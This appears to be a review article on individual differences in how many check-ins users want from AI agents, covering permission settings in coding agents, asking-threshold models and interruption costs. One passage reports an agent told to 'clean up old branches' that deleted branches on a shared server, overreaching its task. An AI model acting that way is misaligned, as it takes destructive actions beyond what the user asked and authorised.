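# Individual differences in how much confirmation users want from AI agents

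## What is a check-in, and in what ways can users differ about it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Those actions have effects outside the conversation, so every agent needs a way to determine when to proceed and when to stop and ask the user. Users disagree about when an agent should ask. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the task, since deleting a database calls for more care than renaming a file. Some comes from the situation or how long someone has used agents, and some seems to come from differences between individuals. The evidence is scattered across research on interruption, permission prompts, assistants that offer help unasked and, most recently, coding agents.

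Suppose an agent has to book a ride to the airport, answer a hotel's email about the arrival time, and delete last year's itinerary from a shared folder. Maria lets it answer the email and delete the file, but she wants to see the ride before the agent pays for it. Tom doesn't mind which car he gets, but he wants to read the email before it goes out under his name and check the file before it's deleted. Even if both end up with the same results, an agent that stopped only where Maria wants it to would interrupt Tom about the car and email his hotel without letting him read the message first.

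### The basic terms

A check-in is any point at which an agent stops and asks its user to make a decision. In a confirmation request, the agent asks the user to approve or refuse an action it proposes, such as booking a particular car at a given price for 6:40. In a clarifying question, the agent asks what the user meant, such as which airport or how much luggage, before it has chosen an action.

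Many users want both confirmation requests and clarifying questions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, where a confirmation request would be enough, and 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, which calls for a clarifying question. The developers' most common reason for stepping in while an agent was working was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% cited an imminent risky or destructive command. A well-placed confirmation request can catch a risky command, but it does much less to correct an agent that has already spent an hour on the wrong problem.

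A check-in policy is the rule an agent uses to decide whether to ask the user or go ahead. Maria's might be "ask before spending money", and Tom's "ask before anything goes out in my name or gets deleted". The rule may be written into the product's code, chosen in a setting, or left to the agent's judgement. Auto-approval is a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to approve each action. The actions may still be checked, because several products now have a second AI model review them in the user's place.

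Check-in policies are distinct from limits on what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, separates the sandbox mode, which sets the files and network resources the agent can technically access, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. A user can tighten the sandbox in order to get fewer check-ins, and this trade-off seems common. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

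### What users can differ about

Users differ most obviously in how often they want check-ins, but frequency alone is a poor description of what they want. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that approvals defeat the point of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The number of approvals, however, depends on how finely the agent divides the work. Approving thirty edits one at a time takes thirty check-ins, while approving a single plan that covers them takes one and gives the user the same control over roughly the same changes.

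Users also differ about which actions should prompt a check-in, as Maria and Tom do. But a list of actions will not always capture what a user wants, because some people want check-ins to depend on the state of the work, such as how long the agent has been running, rather than on a particular action. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had named excess time or budget as a reason for stepping in, 63% wanted a check-in when an agent's time or usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

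Users can also differ about when they want a check-in. Before the work, the agent might ask the user to approve a plan, and during the work it might ask to run a particular command. Near the end, it might leave a decision to the user, such as whether to send a drafted email or permanently delete an old itinerary it has moved to the bin. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents as they worked, and 52.3% reported checking the result once the agent had finished. Some people did both, and neither habit is the same as wanting check-ins, since someone who watches the screen and interrupts at will may need the agent to ask very little.

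The form of a check-in is the least studied of these differences. A confirmation request can be a bare command with two buttons, or it can include an explanation, a preview of the change or a choice between alternatives. Users also focus on different parts of the request. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 31.8% check the named file, while 25.2% focus on the command or the title. The preview may matter most. In Wu and colleagues' data, developers who habitually inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to readily approve four kinds of sensitive action, although careful code reviewers in general were not. This is a correlation in self-reports, and people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful with commands too. A user who rejects a command may object to that command or to the whole approach, and the agent can't tell which from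 a plain "no". Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which they mean.

### Approving an action is not the same as wanting no question

Suppose Maria has used her agent for a year and has approved every one of its 200 ride bookings. It is tempting to infer that the agent should stop asking. But Maria may like to know what she is paying before she pays it, or use the request to notice that her calendar is wrong, or want to keep the option of refusing on the one day when it matters. Her 200 approvals are evidence about whether she wants the rides. On whether she wants the agent to book them without her they are nearly silent, because a user who finds the requests pointless would have produced the same record. (Whether a request that she almost never refuses is worth its interruption is a question of costs, which the next section takes up.)

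One prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how the two matters come apart. As Anthropic documents it, in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests in the user's place, the agent still asks the user the first time it wants to read a file outside its working directories. The user can give any of four answers:

| | Ask again next time | Settle it from now on |
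|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read | "Yes, but ask again next time" | Yes, and allow such reads in future |
| Refuse the read | "No, and ask again next time" | No, and block such reads in future |

Maria's attitude to rides belongs in the upper left cell. Most permission prompts have no option that matches this cell. They let users approve once or permanently, and a user who approves once might want to see the next request or might just be clicking the nearest button.

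Some people want the agent to ask even though they usually say yes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer that the agent ask each time, while 20.6% say they approve requests by default. Someone from either group could leave a log that is almost all approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic links the prompts to approval fatigue, the decline in attention to confirmation requests as they are repeated. That explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that most of what a coding agent proposes is fine, and that users read the requests and agreed. The acceptance rate fits both explanations, and it would also fit a population of users who want to be asked each time and usually say yes.

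A user who doesn't want to be asked questions has not thereby approved whatever the agent does. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given.

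### Preferences, settings and clicks

Studies measure how much users want check-ins in three ways: by what people tell a researcher they want (stated preference), by what they have chosen or left unchanged in a product (settings), and by what they do when a prompt appears (behaviour). Each measure can mislead, and the results are often discussed as if they all measured the same thing.

Users' stated preferences depend on how the question is asked. Wu and colleagues first asked about autonomy using a five-level scale based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Pilot participants found it hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler scale running from close supervision to independent work. A change of scale like this can change a respondent's answer even if their view of agents stays the same. People also answer surveys with a particular task in mind, and the researcher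 seldom knows which one.

A setting records only a choice among the available options. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that until April 2026, Codex users could choose a default mode that required frequent approval or a full-access mode with little oversight. Users who wanted a moderate number of check-ins had to choose one of the two, so a count of settings at that time would have shown two groups with no one in between. Settings can also change for reasons that have little to do with what the user wants. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user who always chooses the mode limited to a pre-approved list reports having restored it at least ten times after it reverted. In another thread there, *Run mode not respected*, someone replying accepts the complaint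 that a pre-checked box on a single approval could change a user's mode everywhere. These individual complaints can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that the mode on a user's machine may not be the one the user chose.

Behaviour at the prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, because a click on "approve" does not show whether the user read the request. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7% believe they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% say they skim them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers reported requiring approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% reported often approving at least one type of action without close review. These groups must overlap, so at least a quarter of the developers did both. It is unclear which behaviour reflects their real preference. They may want the safeguard for the rare bad command and tolerate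 the other prompts, or they may have given up on it. All these figures are self-reported, and people probably underreport inattention.

### What current agents let users set

The documentation for the main products, in versions dated between May and late November 2026, describes a fairly similar set of controls. Most have modes that set how much the agent asks by default. Users can also add standing rules, set in advance, that allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. Cursor's *Run Modes* and Anthropic's pages for Claude Code give the most detail. OpenAI lists three common approval policies for Codex and has separate options for the email and other apps that a user connects to ChatGPT. Those options are the closest to Tom's hotel correspondence. Anthropic also has a guide to its browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

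| Product | How the user sets the amount of asking | Rules and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual: asks before most edits, commands and network use. acceptEdits: edits files in the working directory freely. Plan: holds edits until the user approves a plan. Auto: a second model reviews actions. dontAsk: refuses whatever would need a question. bypassPermissions: runs nearly everything | Allow, ask and deny rules; deny rules hold in every mode |
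| Codex | untrusted: asks before commands outside a trusted set. on-request: asks when it needs to leave the sandbox. never: no approval prompts | The user can keep some categories of prompt and have Codex reject the others automatically |
| Cursor | Allowlist: runs listed actions without asking. Auto-review: a second model reviews what the list and the sandbox do not cover. Run Everything: no prompts | Plain-English instructions, such as sending every command for a given cloud service to approval |
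| Apps connected to ChatGPT | "Always ask", or "Allow read actions" without a question | Options vary with the account, the app and the workspace |
| Claude for Chrome | Approve each action, or always allow actions on a site | Still asks before downloads, entry of sensitive information and granting authorisations |

Each mode combines choices that users might want to make separately, and companies change which modes they offer and which one a session starts in. In May 2026 Cursor closed its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users, who can get the same effect by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty. Anthropic has made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Some products offer finer choices in the approval prompt. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in VS Code, describes approving a single use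 of a tool or choosing a broader scope.

Users can also put their wishes in writing, either in a file or in a message during the work. Codex takes persistent instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code has a similar file, CLAUDE.md. If a user in auto mode tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, the reviewing model treats that message as a reason to block a deployment. However, Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule, and it can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic advises a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

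Nearly all of these controls govern confirmation requests and affect clarifying questions mostly as a side effect. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, cuts permission prompts but also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification, unless the user's prompt or other instructions rely on it asking. A person who wants few approvals and many questions therefore has to tell the agent to ask questions. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, one user describes watching the agent reason about points it was unsure of and then guess. The user's workaround is to write "I love questions" in the prompt and invite the agent to ask about anything unclear. The user requests a control for this and expects that other people would set it for fewer questions.

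## Why would two sensible users want different numbers of check-ins?

Two sensible users can want very different numbers of check-ins because interruptions and mistakes affect them differently. A check-in may take one user half a minute but make the other lose their train of thought, and a mistake that ruins one user's afternoon may be a small nuisance to the other. The usual way of reasoning about this goes back to Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described LookOut, a calendar assistant from Microsoft Research. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may take the next step, and LookOut could start scheduling a meeting before the user asked.

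### Acting, asking and doing nothing

LookOut worked inside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, it estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar or a new appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment as best it could.

Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Without the option of asking, there are four outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the system either provides it or doesn't. Let *a* be how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants the service, and *b* how much worse it is to act when the user doesn't. Setting the expected utilities of acting and doing nothing equal shows that the system should act once the probability that the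 user wants the service exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who hates unexpected windows has a large *b*, so that probability must be higher before the system should open one.

Asking is usually worse than guessing right and better than guessing wrong, so it tends to be best when the system is unsure what the user wants. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1 a right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0.2 and a question 0.8. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants the action is below 25%, acting is best above 75%, and asking is best in between. For a user who finds questions more tiresome, so that a question is worth only 0.7, the range for asking shrinks to between 37.5% and 62.5%. If a question is worth only 0.6, the range disappears and the system should never ask that user, however uncertain it is.

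The dividing points also shift for the same person over a day. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the probability needed for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers that probability. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two dividing points directly. Users who could quantify their annoyance could, in effect, set a personal check-in policy.

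The same reasoning applies to longer lists of options. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents* that if each option's value plotted against the probability is a straight line, the best option can change only where two lines cross. They also warn that a fixed probability cut-off may not be right when the content or risk of the action varies.

### The asking threshold

An agent with a task to do is in a different position from LookOut, because the user has already asked for something. What remains open is whether to take the next step with or without the user's approval. Four quantities matter:

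- *p*, the chance that the user would object to the action
- *L*, the loss if the agent takes an action the user didn't want
- *c*, the cost of a check-in to the user
- *r*, the share of unwanted actions that the user catches when asked

Going ahead costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c* every time, plus the loss from unwanted actions that the user approves by mistake, which averages (1 − *r*)*pL*. Asking is therefore cheaper when *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

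*rpL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(*rL*)

The asking threshold, *c*/(*rL*), is the probability of an objection above which asking is worthwhile for a given user. If *c* is larger than *rL*, the threshold is above 100% and a check-in is never worthwhile.

This is a simple case of a more general rule that also covers clarifying questions. In Dong, Hu and colleagues' *Value of Information* (2026), an agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its final choice, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds *c*, the burden of the question. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. The researchers set *c* themselves, so the results show how to use it once it is known, but not how it varies between people.

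Very roughly, *c* and *r* belong to the person, *L* to the action and *p* to the agent. None of them belongs there entirely:

| Term | What depends on the person | What depends on the action | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of an objection | Tastes, and wishes they never wrote down | How many ways there are to get it wrong | How well it has understood the task |
| *L*, loss | What a mistake costs them in time, money or embarrassment | Whether anyone can undo it | Whether it can repair the damage |
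| *c*, cost of a check-in | What else they are doing | How much there is to read | How and when it presents the request |
| *r*, share caught | Knowledge and attention | How visible the fault is | What evidence it shows |

*p* depends partly on the agent. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at something and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a human first. If its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The choice depends on this robot's accuracy, even if a better robot could diagnose the failure easily. The cost of asking matters as much. As that cost rises from 1 to 3 to 6, the accuracy below which the robot should ask falls from 82% to 59% to 24%, and at a cost of 10 it should never ask.

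For *c*, the time needed to read a request and click is only the start. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention, and they charge separately for notifying the person, for the person's time in answering, and for the delay to each task. They prove that no rule based on each task's own state alone is optimal, because one agent's question can hold up another's. A developer with six agents running may therefore have a much higher *c* than the same developer with one. (How much interruptions cost in practice, and whether some people pay more than others, is the subject of the next section.)

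The best figures for *r* come from an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send them a harmless-looking file that it built from the raw invoices. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, which makes *r* 0.45. The best display quoted the user's restriction and showed where the file's contents came from. It reduced approvals to 24.2%, raising *r* to about 0.76, but the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3.

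So a more informative request raises both *r* and *c*, and its effect on the asking threshold depends on which rises faster. If *c* is only the decision time, *c*/*r* rises from about 36 seconds to 44 with the better display, which justifies slightly fewer check-ins. If the user needs more than about eight additional seconds to get back to other work, the better display justifies slightly more. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and only 20 people used each display. Half of the requests were bad, and someone who meets one bad request in a hundred would probably catch a smaller share of them.

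Users may not be able to report their own *r* either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants with a new interface found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected ratings of 23 kinds of agent failure and identified some that people consider severe but hard to notice. The high *L* of these failures is a reason to ask, but asking won't help much when *r* is low. A better display, or a limit on what the agent can reach, may do more good than another confirmation request.

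### Two users and a hundred actions

Suppose user A watches the agent while it works, so a check-in takes half a minute. An unwanted action would take A an hour to repair, and A catches 90% of them when asked. A's asking threshold is 0.5/(0.9 × 60), or about 0.9%. User B is concentrating on something else, so a check-in takes five minutes. B has good backups, so an unwanted action would take 20 minutes to repair, and B catches only half of them when asked. B's threshold is 5/(0.5 × 20), or 50%.

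Both use the same agent, which proposes the same 100 actions, with the same chances that the user would object:

| Number of actions | Chance of an objection | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2% | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 20 | 3% | Ask | Go ahead |
| 8 | 20% | Ask | Go ahead |
| 2 | 60% | Ask | Ask |
| 100 | | 30 check-ins | 2 check-ins |

It may seem reckless to let an agent take eight actions that each have a one-in-five chance of being unwelcome. But asking B about all eight would cost 40 minutes and save 16 on average. For A, asking about the twenty actions at 3% costs 10 minutes and saves about 32. Each of them is right to want what they want, and each would be badly served by the other's policy. (What they would lose under a shared policy is a matter for a later section.)

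The two thresholds differ by a factor of 54, the product of a 10-fold difference in interruption cost, a 3-fold difference in loss and a 1.8-fold difference in catch rate. If A had B's interruption cost and nothing else changed, A's check-ins would fall from 30 to 10. Changing only A's loss or only A's catch rate to match B's would leave the number at 30, because no group of actions lies between the old threshold and the new one. The same modest difference between two people can therefore have no effect on the number of check-ins for one kind of work and a large effect for another.

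A better agent wouldn't necessarily bring A's and B's ideal numbers of check-ins closer together. If each action were half as likely to draw an objection, B should get no check-ins, while A should still get 30. Of A's original 30 requests, only about three or four would concern something A didn't want, so A would approve roughly nine in ten. A policy that fits A perfectly would therefore produce an approval rate close to the one Anthropic reports for Claude Code.

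The simple threshold only covers going ahead and asking, but sometimes the agent should skip the action. *CATWAY* (2026) lets a robot execute a command, ask about it or refuse it, with cut-offs that depend on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that users lose 20 minutes when the agent skips an action they did want. For the two actions at 60%, B would lose 8 minutes on average if the agent skipped, 11 if it asked and 12 if it went ahead, so the agent shouldn't check in with B even on those two. A would lose about 4 minutes if the agent asked and 8 if it skipped, so it should still ask A.

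Users can also mistakenly refuse something they wanted. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants refused 8.3% of the legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 14.2% with the best display. These mistakes make check-ins less useful, which raises the threshold for asking.

### Check-ins inside a long task

The asking threshold treats each action separately, but an agent's early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If it picks the wrong dates at step 3 of booking a trip, the hotel, flight and restaurant reservations will all be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask where to place confirmations in such a task so that the whole job takes the least time.

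In the first stage of the study, eight people supervised three existing agents on five tasks, such as turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, they mostly followed the same cycle. They compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation), went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it redid the rest (redo). But two people who knew the video game Overcooked well skipped straight to the key moments, and in two trials participants preferred to fix a minor error in the finished file themselves.

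The model puts a time on each part of the cycle. Let *i* be the last step the user has verified and *j* the step after which the agent will next ask. The expected time to finish the task from *i* is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(no error) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *T*\*(*m*−1)]

Here *T*\*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *k*, and the sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j* where the first error might be. The first term is the time the check takes. If the check finds no error, the agent carries on from *j*. Otherwise, finding and correcting the error and repeating work take extra time, and the last verified step is the one before the error. The user always checks after the final step, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards to find the best places for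 the other checks.

Confirmations should be further apart when each one takes longer. They should also be further apart for a user who diagnoses errors quickly, since that user loses less time when a mistake is found late. The best spacing also depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, an agent that gets each step right at most 70% of the time should stop for confirmation after nearly every step, while one that is right 99% of the time should stop only at the end.

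Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task once with the model's intermediate confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate confirmations cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They cut it by 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer.

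Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate confirmations, seven preferred to confirm only at the end, and two had no preference. The conditions favoured intermediate checks. All six trials that compared the two methods contained an error, whereas by the model's figures about a third of such tasks would finish without one, and in those an intermediate check can only add time. The participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked. Waiting took up 78% of the total time, and the model counts all of this as time lost to the user. Someone who does other work while waiting loses less time when the agent has to repeat steps, but each confirmation interrupts that work.

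The remaining 19% is only nine people, too few to support firm conclusions. If the seven who preferred a single check were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. Their reasons could also differ. Some may diagnose errors quickly, like the experienced Overcooked players, in which case fewer checks would be optimal for them under the model. Others may have happened to get errors late in the task, which would make the intermediate checks look like a waste of time to anyone. Comparing each person's preference with their own times and error positions would help separate these cases. Preferences also varied by task within one person, a participant who wanted frequent checks for planning a trip and a single check for groceries.

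The 81% who preferred intermediate checks may still want very different amounts of checking, because they chose only between one schedule and a single check at the end. Time doesn't seem to have been the only consideration. 71% of participants agreed that the intermediate checks saved time and 63% that they lowered the mental burden, so some must have preferred the checks without agreeing that they saved time, and some without agreeing that they lowered the burden.

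To fit the schedule to one user, an agent would need to know how long that user takes to confirm and diagnose, and how much waiting inconveniences them. It wouldn't need their correction time, since the user has to correct every error wherever the checks are. In the experiment, the researchers used averages from a pilot with ten people, recalibrated them as the study went on, and left personalisation to future work. Setting the asking threshold for one user also requires *L* and *r*, and *r* is particularly hard to measure for one person. User A's 30 check-ins would contain only three or four unwanted actions, far too few to tell someone who catches 90% from someone who catches 60%.

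### Control, learning and accountability

In both models, a check-in is valuable only for the mistakes it catches or the time it saves. Neither explains why Maria, who approves every ride her agent proposes, still wants to see each one. To account for her preference, one could subtract the value she places on being asked, in itself, from *c*, the burden of the interruption. If that value is greater than *c*, her threshold falls below zero and the agent should ask about every ride, even if it is certain she will agree.

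Some evidence suggests that people value control in this way. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each game. Of the participants, 44% preferred an adviser that proposed moves for them to accept or change, and 19% preferred a delegate that played for them. Yet only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. A wish for control could explain the preference, but so could a mistaken belief in one's own bargaining skill. The clearest gains were also for groups, so individuals may not have noticed what they were giving up. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, found that respondents who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, which suggests a different motive. Such people might be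 happy to let an agent pay their bills but want a say in every line of a letter to a friend, even if they were equally likely to object to the agent's choices in both tasks.

Learning can justify a check-in that looks wasteful on its own. Tang and colleagues count an answer's effect on later decisions as part of the value of asking. User B shouldn't get a check-in for any one of the eight actions at 20%, but if all eight are of the same kind and one answer would settle them all, a single five-minute question would save B 16 minutes on average. B may therefore want to set standing rules early on and hear very little afterwards. Users learn from check-ins too. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work you check until they have got it right a few times. Zhou and colleagues expect that as agents improve, check-ins will matter less for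 catching errors and more for keeping the user's trust at the right level, a benefit their formula doesn't include.

Users may also want check-ins because they are accountable for the outcome, which is harder to measure in minutes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people may be especially reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions, and that delegating can shift accountability. Someone who has to answer for a decision may want to make it themselves, whether or not they would catch a mistake. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a strict limit on what the agent may do, whatever the expected benefit. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A bookkeeper who must be able to say that she approved each payment needs a check-in for every payment, even if she never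 refuses one.

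## How much does an interruption cost, and does the cost vary from person to person?

In the example of users A and B, a check-in took half a minute of A's time and five minutes of B's, and this tenfold difference was the main reason their asking thresholds differed. Those figures were hypothetical, but studies of interruptions at work provide real ones, mostly for software developers. They suggest that a badly timed interruption can take up far more time than answering it does. They provide less evidence on whether the same interruption takes more time from one person than another, because most of them compare kinds of interruption, moments in the work or software designs, and average the results across people.

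### Why an interruption costs more than the time it takes

Approving a command takes a few seconds. The larger cost is usually getting back to whatever the user was doing before. Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues (2018), in *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, explain this cost with a theory of memory. While someone's attention is elsewhere, the information they need for the first task becomes harder to recall. In the theory, the activation of a memory, meaning how readily it comes to mind, is

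Λ = ln(*n*/√*T*)

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the memory and *T* is how long they have had it. If *T* quadruples and the person hasn't used the memory again, its activation falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. Meanwhile the interrupting tasks leave memories of their own, which raise the level that the first memory has to exceed. The probability of recalling it is 1/(1 + e^(−γ/*s*)), where γ is the gap between its activation and that level, and *s* sets how sharply recall depends on the gap. When the gap is zero, the person has a 50% chance of remembering where they were.

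Long interruptions should therefore disrupt work more than short ones, and several interruptions on top of one another should disrupt it more than a single one. Interruptions should barely affect some tasks, such as answering emails, because a person has little to keep in mind between one email and the next.

The formula also gives one reason why people might differ. Someone who has used a piece of knowledge many times has a large *n* and can be away from it for longer. In a survey by Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues, 83% of developers said that switching tasks hurts their performance when they know little about the work or are still learning it. But this kind of difference depends on both the person and the task. The same developer may recover in a minute when interrupted in code she wrote herself but need 15 minutes in code she inherited last week.

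Estimates of how long it takes to recover from an interruption vary widely. One developer in the survey put it at 5 to 20 minutes. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues also cite an analysis of 10,000 programming sessions by 86 programmers, who often spent 15 to 30 minutes rebuilding their understanding of the work before resuming it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. These figures describe people returning to a task they had left. A developer who glances at a command and clicks "approve" may never have left their task, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on recovery time after a check-in than to a typical value.

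Even so, the range is wide enough to change how many check-ins a user should want. If each check-in took user A 15 minutes instead of half a minute, A's asking threshold would rise from 0.9% to about 28%, and the number of check-ins would fall from 30 to two.

### What developers report and what their logs contain

The survey went to 800 developers, and 132 responded. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues also examined 100 interruptions per person from the work records of 17 developers at a software company in Calgary. They measured how disruptive an interruption was by how long the interrupted task stayed suspended and how many further interruptions occurred before the developer returned to it.

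In the study's survey, 81% of respondents said that external interruptions, such as a colleague's question, disrupt them more than self-interruptions, where they choose to switch tasks. In the logs, however, self-interruptions were more disruptive for all five kinds of work: programming, testing, architecture, interface design and deployment.

The developers may still be right about how interruptions affect them. The reason they gave most often for interrupting themselves was being blocked on a task (30%), and a blocked task stays suspended until something unblocks it, even if the developer then gets back into it easily. The length of a suspension also doesn't measure stress or irritation. Many of those who found external interruptions worse said they could not control when these came, and losing control can be unpleasant even if it takes no extra time.

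There are other reasons to doubt what people report, though. Respondents tended to rate the kind of work they did in their own job as the most vulnerable to interruption. And 89% thought interruptions have a high or moderate negative effect on architecture design, but in the logs, architecture tasks were less vulnerable than other kinds wherever the difference was significant. If an agent asked users how much interruptions disrupt their work, their answers would be useful for learning how they feel about interruptions but less reliable for estimating the time lost.

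A confirmation request is an external interruption, but a user who receives none may keep interrupting their own work to check on the agent. For an anxious user, turning off the requests could replace one kind of interruption with the other. Nobody in this study was supervising an agent, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The study provides only limited evidence about differences between people. In the survey, how disruptive people found external interruptions did not correlate with their experience, the size of their team or the number of projects they worked on. In the logs, less experienced developers left interrupted testing tasks suspended for longer, but experience alone made no significant difference for programming, architecture or interface design. Because experience varies only between people, these comparisons rest on 17 developers, however many interruptions each contributed,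 and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues could have tested for individual differences more directly, because their logs contain 100 interruptions from each person. That is enough to estimate how much of the variation in suspension length lies between developers and how much lies between one developer's own interruptions. Instead, they pooled the interruptions and compared their characteristics, such as whether the new task belonged to a different project. Switching to another project lengthened the suspension of programming, architecture and deployment tasks. For someone running several agents, this suggests that a request about their current project will interrupt their work for less time than a request about a different one.

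Developers differ in how much they are interrupted. Respondents' estimates of the share of their task switches that had an outside cause ranged from 10% to 90%, with a mean of 54%. Two people who react the same way to a single interruption could therefore feel differently about an agent that adds more, because one may already be interrupted much more than the other.

### Assistants that offer help unasked

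Studies of proactive assistants more closely resemble the situation of an agent's user, because the software chooses when to interrupt. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, built an assistant that reads a programmer's code and offers suggestions in a side panel when the programmer pauses. Each of 65 students spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order.

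| Version | Wait before offering | Suggestions at a time | Increase in test cases passed, against ordinary chat | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview (can also show the change in the user's code) | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version differed in more than frequency, because it also lacked some of the prompts that guided suggestions in the other versions. Its users got more done than they did with ordinary chat, but fewer than half preferred it, and several called it distracting or annoying. Users of the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than users of the Suggest version (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although later tests found no significant differences in these counts. Interruptions can therefore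 bother users even while their output goes up, and an agent that judged its check-ins only by how fast the work got done would miss this.

This is good evidence that the design affects acceptance. Chen and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the three groups should be similar, and we can treat the shares as one population's choices. If 90% would accept the Suggest version and only 47% the persistent one, at least 43% would accept the first and reject the second, which has a shorter timer and makes a few more suggestions. However, each group had only about 20 people, so the 47% result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 68%.

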